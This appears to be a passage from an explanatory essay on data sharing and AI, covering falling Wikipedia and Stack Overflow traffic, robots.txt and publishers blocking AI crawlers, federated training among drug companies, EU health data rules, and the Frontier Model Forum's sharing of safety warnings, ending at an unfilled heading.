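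Estimates of how much Google's AI summaries reduce traffic to Wikipedia vary with the measure. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington finding that the summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. Another estimate, which covers only articles exposed to the summaries, is a 15% fall in daily traffic.

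Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, offers better evidence on whether people also contribute less. Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites. Readers' ratings of posts hardly changed, though they should have risen if ChatGPT had taken over only the easy questions.

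Stack Overflow had other problems. The number of new questions had been declining before ChatGPT, newcomers complained that moderators closed their questions too quickly, and an archive of millions of answers left fewer new questions to ask. Layoffs at technology companies may also have reduced demand in early 2023. The comparison controls for causes that affected all the sites equally, but not for those specific to Stack Overflow. However, the gradual causes can't easily explain a sudden drop.

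Gordon Burtch and two colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell most on topics ChatGPT handled well, which also suggests that the chatbot contributed to the fall. But they found no similar fall in programming communities on Reddit, where people come to talk as well as to get answers. ChatGPT probably caused much of the early fall, and Stack Overflow was unusually exposed because many of its users wanted only an answer.

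### The crawlers' dilemma and the publishers' dilemma

Suppose another crawl of a site is worth 2 to a developer and costs the host 5. The developer will go ahead, because the host bears the cost. If ten developers do the same, together they gain 20 and the host loses 50.

A developer that cares about the long run has a similar problem. Suppose an AI search company could spend 3 on sending readers back to its sources, and this would preserve future content worth a total of 10 to all such companies. A company with no rivals would spend the money. If five equal companies shared the benefit, each would get back only 2 for the 3 it spent, so none would spend it.

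Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, combines this dilemma with the publishers' own in a formal model. A publisher keeps its site open to AI crawlers if

r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

where θ is the quality of its content, from 0 to 1, and r is what search visitors would bring in per unit of quality. The AI search companies keep a fraction e of that value by answering readers themselves. A publisher that closes earns ω per unit of quality from subscriptions or licences instead, less a fixed cost κ.

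Suppose r is 10, ω is 6 and κ is 2. Every publisher stays open until the companies keep 60% of the value. If they keep 80%, a publisher of the highest quality earns 2 by staying open and 4 by closing, while one with a quality of 0.4 earns 0.8 by staying open and 0.4 by closing. Publishers with a quality above 0.5 earn more by closing, so they close. If quality is evenly spread, half the publishers close and the average quality of the rest is half what it was. The open web is then worth a quarter as much to developers as before.

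Competition between AI search companies makes this worse. Suppose the long-run value of the open web falls in a straight line as they keep more, reaching zero at 90%. In Peyronnet's model, a single far-sighted company would keep 45% and leave the web with half its value. Two companies would keep 60% and leave a third of it, while five would keep 75% and leave a sixth. Companies that looked only at today's answers could destroy the open web.

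The model assumes that publishers write for the income from visits, which is roughly true of newspapers but not of Wikipedia's volunteers. It also leaves out a weakness in the publishers' position. One newspaper closing barely affects a developer, which can find the same news elsewhere. If all newspapers closed, developers might have to pay, but each newspaper would be tempted to stay open and take the others' readers.

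### robots.txt, line by line

Publishers usually announce that they are closed in robots.txt, a short text file at the top level of a website. The format dates from the mid-1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force made it a formal specification in 2022. A news site's file might read as follows:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `User-agent: GPTBot` | The next rule is for OpenAI's training crawler |
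| `Disallow: /` | Fetch nothing from this site |
| `User-agent: CCBot` | The next two rules are for Common Crawl |
| `Disallow: /archive/` | Stay out of the archive |
| `Allow: /archive/free/` | This part of the archive is an exception |
| `User-agent: *` | The next rule is for every crawler not named above |
| `Disallow: /search` | Stay out of the site's search pages |

The more specific rule applies, so CCBot may fetch the free part of the archive. It may also fetch the search pages, which may surprise the owner, because a crawler named in the file ignores the rules for unnamed crawlers.

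The file does not block crawlers, so the server will still deliver a page to one that ignores the rules or never reads them. An owner can set the server to refuse requests from GPTBot, but this relies on the name sent with the request, which can be false.

The rules also cover which crawlers can fetch a page, while many owners care more about how the page is used afterwards. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out, a site might block GPTBot but admit the crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them. If OpenAI trained on users' chats, text from those pages could still end up in a model. Site owners face a harder choice with Google, because the crawler that lists a site in search also supplies the AI summaries above the results.

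### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of these restrictions. It covered about 14,000 websites behind C4 and two other training sets derived from Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 of these sites supplied the most text, and the researchers picked another 10,000 at random. They used the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, to read each site's robots.txt file month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

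In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Restrictions grew fastest among news sites, where the restricted share of text from the largest sites rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

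These figures overstate how much text any one developer lost access to, because text counted as restricted if its website barred even one crawler. Website owners mostly barred the organizations they knew. Among C4's largest sources, restrictions on OpenAI covered 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta.

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. They counted sites rather than text, so their results do not show how much has changed since the audit. As Peyronnet's model predicts, better sources blocked GPTBot more often. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

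Online shops have less reason to block AI crawlers, because a chatbot that recommends a product may bring them customers. Only 4% of shopping sites blocked GPTBot. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found in October 2026 that only 17.9% of 569 startups' sites named an AI crawler in robots.txt.

Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose more visitors than they expect. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers. They compared publishers that blocked early with those that blocked later or never, and found that visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. A separate panel of human browsing showed a similar but less certain fall, so lost bot traffic probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. The main results come from only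 30 newspaper sites and predate Google's introduction of AI summaries in May 2024, so blocking could have a different effect now.

The damage to AI models has so far been modest. Common Crawl cites a 2025 finding that models lose almost no general knowledge when developers obey robots.txt. Peyronnet notes that the losses are larger in specialised fields when major publishers leave. Widely known facts appear in many places, but a medical journal may be the only source for its results.

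### Which crawlers obey

In controlled tests in 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected robots.txt. In a broader study that year, however, Taein Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt rules on a university's servers, watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days, and found that bots were less likely to obey stricter rules. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely read the file.

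TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for bot access, reported that 3.3% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt rules in late 2024, rising to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers are alarmed about bots, and its customers' sites may attract unusually persistent ones.

Some of these requests may come from impostors. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier work that attributed part of the apparent disobedience to bots using another company's name. AI companies' bots also sometimes pose as ordinary browsers, so they are not counted. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search firm Perplexity of doing this, which Perplexity denied. Large developers with reputations to protect thus seem to follow publishers' rules for AI training crawlers, but publishers have much less control over everyone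 else.

### Attempts at repair

Five schemes try to give publishers more control or some income:

| Scheme | What a publisher can do | What it had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| IETF preferences | State in a common format how others may use a page | Drafts, with work continuing in June 2026 |
| EU opt-out | Reserve its rights against copying for AI | Legal force, with some doubt about valid formats |
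| Really Simple Licensing | Attach prices and conditions to robots.txt | A finished specification in December 2025 |
| Cloudflare's charge per crawl | Refuse a page until the crawler pays | A limited trial from July 2025, alongside much wider blocking |
| Wikimedia's paid service | Sell heavy users a better feed | Paying customers, including Google and Meta |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group in early 2025 to let websites, for example, accept search while refusing AI training. The group had hoped to finish that summer, but a year later Skrenta's *Q2 2026 Update* still described the standards as work in progress. Publishers and AI companies disagree about where search ends and AI use begins, and a lot of money is at stake now that search engines write answers. Cloudflare has acted as a sponsor and begun adding a similar line of its own to the robots.txt files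 it manages for customers. This could settle the format before the working group does, but crawlers could still ignore the line.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable, but the directive does not name a format. One format designed for this purpose, the TDM Reservation Protocol, has few users. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to find and respect these reservations. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court ruled that a ban written in ordinary language in a photo agency's terms had not been machine-readable in 2021. The ruling could have wide effects, because Longpre and colleagues found that written terms restricted 45% of the text in C4, many times as much as robots.txt did.

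Really Simple Licensing links robots.txt to a file of licence terms, such as a fee for each crawl or for each AI answer that draws on a page. Its founders also want to negotiate for many publishers at once, as music societies do when they collect royalties. That would address the problem of a newspaper that closes its site to crawlers on its own. More than 1,500 organisations backed version 1.0, but no leading AI developer had publicly agreed to pay under it when it was released. Like the first firms to sign their images, publishers had adopted a standard whose value depends on another group adopting it too.

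Cloudflare can do more because it stands between many websites and their visitors. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), over 16% of global internet traffic passes through its network. In its trial, a crawler that requests a page is quoted a price and can either pay or leave. Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. In July 2025, it also began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, so the owners no longer had to act to keep them out. Its figures from that period show why publishers might agree. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, while Anthropic's fetched tens of thousands. Visits from mobile apps often go uncounted, but this can hardly explain so large a gap.

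Wikimedia began charging heavy commercial users in 2021 while keeping Wikipedia open. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the articles, so the paid service relies on selective incentives, which are benefits reserved for those who pay. These are speed, convenient formats and reliable delivery. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the foundation charges Google and Meta and slows access for some scrapers. The fees still make up only a few per cent of the foundation's income. A newspaper couldn't easily adopt this arrangement, because it has to pay reporters as well as server costs.

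### Who can afford a closed web?

Crawler blocks and licensing fees could protect the largest developers from competition. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers after licensing deals but blocked those of other developers. A new company may have to negotiate separately with each publisher, or do without text that its rivals have.

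Even a low price per page would be harder for Common Crawl to pay than for a large AI developer. At a tenth of a cent per page, a crawl the size of Common Crawl's latest would cost $2.2 million, and twelve a year would cost about $26 million. That is less than 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI. Common Crawl's running costs are in the millions, so it would have to stop crawling or collect far fewer pages.

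Publishers could charge companies and give researchers free access, but Common Crawl makes that difficult because it gives the same files to both. Its archive has contributed to more than 12,000 research papers, and it has also supplied AI companies with articles whose publishers sell subscriptions. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that some sites send the full text first and then run code to hide it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't run that code, so it saves the whole article. Skrenta replied that CCBot does not go behind paywalls or log in to any site. Both descriptions may be technically correct, since these sites send CCBot the full text without requiring a login.

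Common Crawl says that it can't edit old files without breaking the archive, so it leaves removed publishers out of later crawls and hides their pages in its search tools. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that one trade group's entry in Common Crawl's opt-out registry lists more than 900 news sites. In June 2026, a separate group of publishers demanded that Common Crawl delete their content altogether.

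Free access has also had unequal effects, since the companies with the most computing power gained the most from it while volunteers and small hosts paid part of the cost. A fair system would probably charge for heavy commercial use and keep access free for research and preservation. EU law already goes some way towards this, since publishers can't use the opt-out against research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine data for scientific research. But a legal right to copy is of little use to a university if Cloudflare blocks its crawler by default.

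Archives have the weakest position because they need to copy nearly everything, have little money and serve future readers. In August 2025, Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's access to its site, saying that AI companies had used the archive to get around Reddit's rules. Researchers who study how websites are restricting access also depend on archived copies. Longpre and colleagues got old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got theirs from Common Crawl.

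## Drug companies that train joint models on private data

Biologists deliberately built the data behind one of AI's best-known scientific successes, whereas AI developers took most of their web text without asking. The biologists' data is in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it. Laboratories in the United States and Britain set up the archive in 1971 with seven structures, and it now holds more than 240,000. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating the work would cost about $24 billion. Governments and charities paid for most of the original work.

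Money alone did not fill the archive, because a scientist who had spent a year working out a structure could publish the findings, keep the detailed coordinates private and stay ahead of rivals. Around 1990, leading journals and public funders began to require scientists to deposit their coordinates in order to publish or receive a grant. Scientists need publications for their careers, so the journals' requirement gave them a selective incentive to share.

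Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, on about 170,000 of these structures. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. DeepMind owed the depositors nothing, and the archive's founders probably would not have objected, since they wanted anyone to be able to use the data.

The archive is much less useful to drug designers, who need structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* page, only about 10,600 of the archive's structures contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have determined many more such structures over decades of research, but they rarely need to publish them, so the journals' rule does not apply.

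### Why companies hoard data

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, set out the case for sharing such data and the reason firms resist. Their argument starts from the fact that data are non-rival. In a simple form of their model, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is its labour, D is the data it can use and η measures how much data matter. Ten firms might each have one unit of data. If they share, each has ten units, and nobody has less than before. With η at 0.06, the central value in their calculations, each firm then produces about 15% more with the same workers.

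In the model, however, the more of its data a firm lets others use, the more likely a competitor is to displace it. Suppose a firm is worth $100 million, and selling its data would bring in $3 million but raise its risk of displacement by five percentage points. The added risk would cost it $5 million in expected value, so it keeps the data. Much of that $5 million isn't a loss to society, because the newcomer would still serve the customers.

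Jones and Tonetti find that giving consumers the rights to their own data would bring sharing close to the best level. That remedy suits data that people generate by shopping or searching, but not a drug company's laboratory results, which no consumer produced. The company also paid for each experiment and might run fewer if its rivals could use the results. This problem does not arise when data are a by-product of sales.

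Drug companies also keep their data secret because publishing a molecule before applying for a patent can make it unpatentable. Even a list of the proteins a company has studied may reveal which diseases it is working on.

### Training a model without moving the data

Federated learning lets companies train a joint model while each keeps its data on its own computers. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for models that learn from people's phones. It works in rounds:

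1. A coordinator sends every company the same copy of a model.
2. Each company trains its copy for a while on its own data, which changes the model's weights.
3. Each company sends back the changes but not the data.
4. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out the improved model for the next round.

In the standard version, the new value of each weight is

w = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_K/n) w_K

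where w₁ is the value that company 1 arrived at, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, K is the number of companies and n is the total number of examples. If a weight starts at 0.50 and two companies with equal amounts of data move it to 0.54 and 0.48, the next round starts at 0.51. If the first company has three times as much data as the second, the next round starts at 0.525. A model has millions or billions of weights, and the coordinator treats them all in this way.

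### MELLODDY

Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, tried training joint models on their private data from 2019 to 2022 in a project called MELLODDY. According to World Pharma Today, the budget was €18.4 million. The drug companies contributed €10 million, the chip maker Nvidia €120,000 and public grants the remaining €8.3 million or so. Public money therefore covered about 45% of the cost of a project whose models would belong to some of the world's richest companies. The argument for public funding was that somebody had to find out whether the method worked, and other industries could use the answer.

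The companies wanted to predict how a molecule would behave in a laboratory test, for instance whether it blocks a certain protein or damages liver cells. They trained a neural network whose lower layers, shared by all ten companies, turned a description of a molecule into features useful for many predictions. Each company had its own output layers above these to predict the results of its own tests. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning*, a 2022 paper from the project, reports more than 100,000 of these prediction tasks.

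This design spared the companies a long negotiation over a common test, because each predicted only its own results. One company's test for liver damage, for example, could differ from another's in its cells, doses and definition of harm. The companies did need to describe molecules in the same way. MELLODDY's *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery* slides present a program that each company ran to convert its own data to a standard format.

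Each company kept its molecules, test results and output layers private. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the overlap between two companies' collections was secret, which made it harder to test the joint model fairly. If one company trained on a molecule that another used for testing, the model would be tested on a molecule it had already been trained on. The companies therefore needed a rule that assigned each molecule to training or testing from its structure alone, so that all ten would put it in the same group without comparing lists.

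The data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. All ten companies' models improved modestly. The joint model closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one in yes-or-no predictions, and 2% in predictions of amounts. A company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 on yes-or-no predictions would have reached about 0.71.

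More encouragingly, a measure of how often the models could give a definite answer at a set level of confidence rose by a median of 12%. Chemists spend much of their time on molecules unlike those they have already tested, so a model that can give definite answers about more of them may be more useful than its average score suggests.

The gains were also uneven, with companies that contributed little data benefiting more than those that contributed a lot. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, as saying, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." A company with a huge collection already has most of the information its model could learn from the others' data.

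MELLODDY had promised to offer its technology to the rest of the industry as a paid service, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. When the project ended, its coordinator, the French AI company Owkin, was inviting companies to form new consortia. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca described the project to Amsen as "an experiment to understand the technology". Later ventures learned from it but have different members and organisers, so its main legacy was probably knowledge of how to run such a project.

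### Five companies and OpenFold3

The AI Structural Biology Network applies federated learning to the structures missing from the Protein Data Bank. Apheris, a Berlin company that sells federated learning software, runs the network for nine drug companies. They started with OpenFold3, an open model that Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University developed with others to reproduce AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had barred commercial use of AlphaFold 3's weights. Drug companies help pay for OpenFold so that they don't have to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

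AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda took part in the first round of joint training. They used 20,167 private structures, which roughly tripled the amount of drug-related data available to the model. They then tested it on 1,056 structures that they had held back. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* page gives the results:

| Share of test structures | Public OpenFold3 | Joint model |
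|---|---|---|
| Drug molecule in the correct position | 28.9% | 46.8% |
| High-quality prediction of where protein and molecule meet | 35.6% | 52.1% |

The joint model also beat the best public model tested by 10 or 11 percentage points on each measure, but it still put the molecule in the wrong place more than half the time.

These gains look much larger than MELLODDY's, but they aren't directly comparable because the baselines differ. MELLODDY compared its joint model with what each company could do alone, which is the comparison a company needs when deciding whether to join. The table instead compares the joint model with a public model trained on none of the private data. Apheris reports that the joint model also outperformed every model trained further on one company's data alone, though that lead is probably smaller than the one in the table. The test structures came from the same five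 companies as the training data, so an outsider working on other proteins might gain less.

AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined a second round, which is some evidence that they found the first worthwhile. AstraZeneca, which had also taken part in MELLODDY, has joined them this time. The new round will train a model to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target as well as where it sits.

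Sources disagree about who benefits from the first model. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the companies would train OpenFold3 "so that the public tool improves for everyone". Apheris now says that the weights belong to the participating companies. *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, an extract from *Nature* on Human Progress, also reports no plans to share the model more widely. Apheris' account is more recent and describes the contracts, so the joint model is almost certainly a club good. The companies also help to fund a public good, the original OpenFold3. Its weights, code and training data remain public, as the OpenFold Consortium announced.

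### Waiting for the slowest company

After long preparation, the joint training took less than ten weeks from the first run to the finished model. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how each company had to approve the software, install it behind its own security and reserve 16 advanced chips for the same month. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, too large to send after every training step, so the companies sent one every ten steps.

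No training round could finish until every company had sent its update. If four companies take two minutes per round and the fifth takes 24 seconds longer, the delay adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds. Apheris could have let the faster companies carry on, but their data would then have had more influence on the model. A company that wasn't ready had to wait for a later training cycle.

This makes timing a weakest-link good, but it is easy to manage because a delay is visible at once and the slow company has no reason to want it. During early runs, engineers from the companies, Apheris and Amazon found the slow network connection and fixed it together. Apheris also found a fault in Nvidia's open-source federated learning software that used up memory until the program crashed. Apheris contributed the fix to the project, so other users got it for free.

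### A pool that nobody wants to fill

Federated learning lowers the cost of sharing data but doesn't give a company a reason to share if it will receive the joint model anyway. In a hypothetical example, three firms have 8,000, 3,000 and 1,000 protein structures. A model trained on n thousand structures is worth 40 − 36/n million dollars to each firm. Contributing costs a firm $0.6 million per thousand structures, including staff time, the risk of a leak and the help to competitors.

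| Firm | Value of a model trained on its own data | Value of a model trained on all 12,000 structures | Cost of contributing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 35.5 | 37 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 28 | 37 | 1.8 |
| Small | 4 | 37 | 0.6 |

If every member receives the same model, the medium firm is better off withholding its data. The model is then worth 36 to it instead of 37, so the firm loses 1 but saves 1.8. In practice it might lose even less, since it could train the joint model further on its own structures. The small firm would lose about 0.3 and save 0.6. If both withhold their data, the joint model is trained only on the large firm's data. The large firm then leaves, because it has paid 4.8 for a model it could have trained by itself.

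*One for One, or All for All* (Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies how much data participants contribute when each wants to reach a target accuracy with as little effort as possible. An arrangement is stable if no participant can cut its own contribution and still reach its target. The paper shows that stable arrangements can require far more data in total than the most efficient one.

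For example, eleven firms might each need one batch of their own data to reach their target, and one firm's data might be half as useful to the other ten as their own. If that firm contributed two batches, everyone would reach the target with two batches in total. But it stops at one because that is all it needs for itself. Each of the other ten then has to add half a batch, which brings the total to six.

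In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Wenshuo Guo and Michael Jordan (2022) model participants who each pay for the data they collect. More data always helps, but by less and less. If every participant gets the same model, only the one with the lowest data costs collects any, and it collects no more than it would have alone, so the joint model is no better than the one it could have trained by itself.

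The proposed remedy is to give better models to firms that contribute more. In the three-firm example, the organiser would offer the medium firm a model whose value rises by slightly more than $0.6 million for each thousand structures it provides. The firm would then do best by contributing all its structures, without any payments being made.

Even if the other two firms contribute everything, the large firm gains 1.5 and loses 4.8 by joining, which leaves it 3.3 worse off than if it had stayed out. This problem doesn't arise in Karimireddy and his colleagues' model because joining has no extra cost there, while drug companies also have to consider what they are giving their rivals. The other two firms could pay the large firm to join. Together they are 39.6 better off with its data and 27.6 better off without it, so any payment between 3.3 and 12 would leave all three firms better off.

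Deliberately giving some members a worse model is wasteful in the same way as turning away a person who would pay only a small fee to join a club. The waste may still be worth accepting if the alternative is no joint model.

Existing schemes use cruder versions of these ideas. In the AI Structural Biology Network, only the companies that take part in a training project get its model. The five companies in the first project each contributed several thousand structures, so none was in quite the position of the large firm in the example. Eli Lilly's TuneLab is an exchange with one sponsor. Smaller companies use models that Lilly has trained on its own data, and in return Lilly trains the models further on their data. More than 600 companies applied, but only about 50 had got in by April 2026, after interviews that partly assessed how rigorous their science was.

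### Checking data that nobody can see

Careful selection matters because members can't inspect one another's data. A company could contribute careless measurements, or thousands of nearly identical structures if the rules reward quantity. It could also withhold its most valuable recent work, and the others would have trouble telling whether it had any.

Data from honest companies can also be inconsistent. Two laboratories may record the same quantity in different units, or one may discard failed experiments while the other keeps them. The five companies that trained OpenFold3 agreed on a common format, on which structures to include and on minimum quality, and each then checked its own data against those rules. The problem is worse for antibodies and other biological drugs because companies test them in more varied ways. Five companies are trying federated learning on such data in a pilot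 called FAITE. A law firm acts as their broker, which may also help them comply with competition law. According to Faegre Drinker's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026), the firm collects information from each company and circulates only anonymous analyses.

The best measure of a company's contribution is its effect on the joint model. An organiser can train the model without that company's data and see how much worse it performs. For five companies, that means five more training runs, each of which could occupy dozens of expensive chips for weeks. Some estimates need less computation, but some of these require the organiser to examine each company's updates separately, which may reveal the company's data.

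In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and two colleagues at MIT showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the images or sentences behind it. This is easiest when the update comes from only a few examples. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing individual updates. Suppose three companies want to change a weight by 2, 5 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 30, 12 and 7, the companies might send 44, −18 and −20. None of these reveals a company's real update, but they add up to the correct total, 6.

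MELLODDY used a secure method of this kind, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023). The method also protects dishonest companies, because a coordinator who sees only the total can't easily tell who sent a useless update. To limit free riding, companies may therefore have to accept weaker secrecy or vet members before they join.

The finished model can also reveal private data. A rival with a copy might test whether it is unusually confident about a certain molecule, which would suggest that another member had studied it. MELLODDY reduced this risk by keeping each company's output layers private. The AI Structural Biology Network gives members a complete model, but Apheris says it attacks the trained models before sharing them to check that they don't reveal sensitive information. Adding random noise to the updates gives stronger protection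 but makes the model less accurate.

### Making new data public instead

Some of the people involved now doubt that more elaborate federated learning is the best use of their effort. Engkvist suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. Existing collections mostly cover molecules relevant to well-known diseases, and companies often didn't record their failures properly, so joint training can't supply the missing data.

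AstraZeneca is part of Ligand-AI, which Pfizer leads with the non-profit Structural Genomics Consortium. Ligand-AI is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and will publish the results. OpenBind, based at Britain's Diamond Light Source particle accelerator, hopes that it and other facilities will eventually determine half a million structures of proteins with molecules attached. That would be almost fifty times the number of drug-related structures that Apheris counted in the Protein Data Bank. OpenBind has already published its first data and a model trained on them. The British government supported the project's first phase, according to Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone*.

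New data are easier to share because they reveal nothing about a company's past research, and researchers can record them in one format from the start. Members also don't need to wonder whether others are withholding data. But any company can use the results without paying, so projects that produce new data face the free-rider problem. Governments can cover part of the cost. Companies that take part may also influence which proteins researchers measure first, which gives them some reason to pay.

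### Compulsory sharing of European health data

The European Union's European Health Data Space regulation requires hospitals, insurers, drug companies and other holders of health data, such as patients' records, to provide the data for approved research, including developing medicines and training AI. Very small companies are exempt. The regulation covers data about people, so it excludes most of the molecular data in MELLODDY and the AI Structural Biology Network.

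A researcher will apply for a permit from a national health data access body. If the body approves, it collects the data from their holders and puts them in a secure computing environment, where the researcher can analyse them but can take out only results that don't identify anyone. Users may not use the data for advertising or to raise someone's insurance premium, and they must publish their findings.

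| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's main detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Research access begins for most kinds of health data |
| March 2031 | Access extends to genetic data and clinical trial data, among others |

In principle, compulsory data sharing removes the temptation to withhold data while others share theirs. It also lets a university or a new company use the data even if it has none to offer, which neither TuneLab nor the AI Structural Biology Network would allow.

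Privacy campaigners objected that the Commission's 2022 proposal let researchers use people's records without asking them. Parliament and the Council added a right to opt out of most research use. Some campaigners wanted researchers to obtain consent first, while many researchers feared that even an opt-out would distort the data. Losing 5% of a million patients at random would hardly affect a model's accuracy, but if 4,000 of the 10,000 patients with a stigmatised illness opt out, the model may work badly even for those who remain. Trust can also fail quickly, as in England, where more than a million people opted out of sharing their health data in a single month in 2021 after the health service announced plans to collect family doctors' records.

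Savona (2026), in *Data value and data governance*, describes the underuse of data as a "tragedy of the anti-commons". Unlike Hardin's pasture, which too many people could use, data has too many people who can block its use, and each refusal seems harmless by itself. One solution in the literature Savona reviews is to give the scattered rights to a single decision-maker that can negotiate for everyone. The new access bodies come close to this, although patients can still refuse and must trust officials they did not choose.

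Drug companies objected that compulsory access could expose trade secrets, especially from clinical trials. The regulation lets an access body impose contracts and technical safeguards, and refuse access if the risk remains serious. The companies' concern is reasonable, because a large trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a company would spend less on the next one if rivals could learn from the results early. But companies could also use an exception for trade secrets as an excuse to withhold ordinary data, and the access body will know less than they do about which claims are true.

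Hospitals and doctors worried about the work of preparing records. Data holders can recover some of the cost through fees, but fees will not make a busy hospital care about the quality of its data. A law can more easily require a hospital to hand over a file than to correct the errors in it. The Protein Data Bank reduced this problem by having specialists check each structure with the scientist who deposited it, usually while the scientist still needed the entry to publish.

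## What rival AI developers tell each other about threats

Rival AI developers warn each other about attacks on their models and about dangerous things the models can do. Recipients can act on a warning immediately, but the sender may admit a weakness, invite a lawsuit or save a competitor the cost of finding the same problem.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The best-known channel for these warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Our mission* page, the Forum is an industry non-profit that is funded by members' fees and does not lobby. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board.

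The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and to publicly acknowledge the models' risks. Their safety reviews must be able to delay or stop a release. They must also promise at least three years of financial support, which makes it harder for a company to join just to collect the warnings members share and then leave.

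In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A way around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Signs that somebody is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model |
| Capabilities of concern | A finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving safeguards, tests and threat detection. All of them must serve safety or security, so a member that learns of a weakness in a rival's model may check its own models for it but may not mention it in a sales pitch. The rule is hard to enforce completely because engineers can't forget what they have read when they return to other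 work.

Outsiders can check who the members are and what the agreement covers, but not how much the members share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safeguards). In May, the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither document gives the number of warnings shared or describes a case.

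Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a weakness before developers have fixed it would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish how many warnings members sent each year and how many led a recipient to change something. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members use the exchange often or hardly at all.

The warnings are a club good because only the six members receive them. As of May 2026, the members did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. An attacker who fails against six companies can try a seventh, so the members have some interest in warning outsiders. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments.

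### Who gains from a warning?

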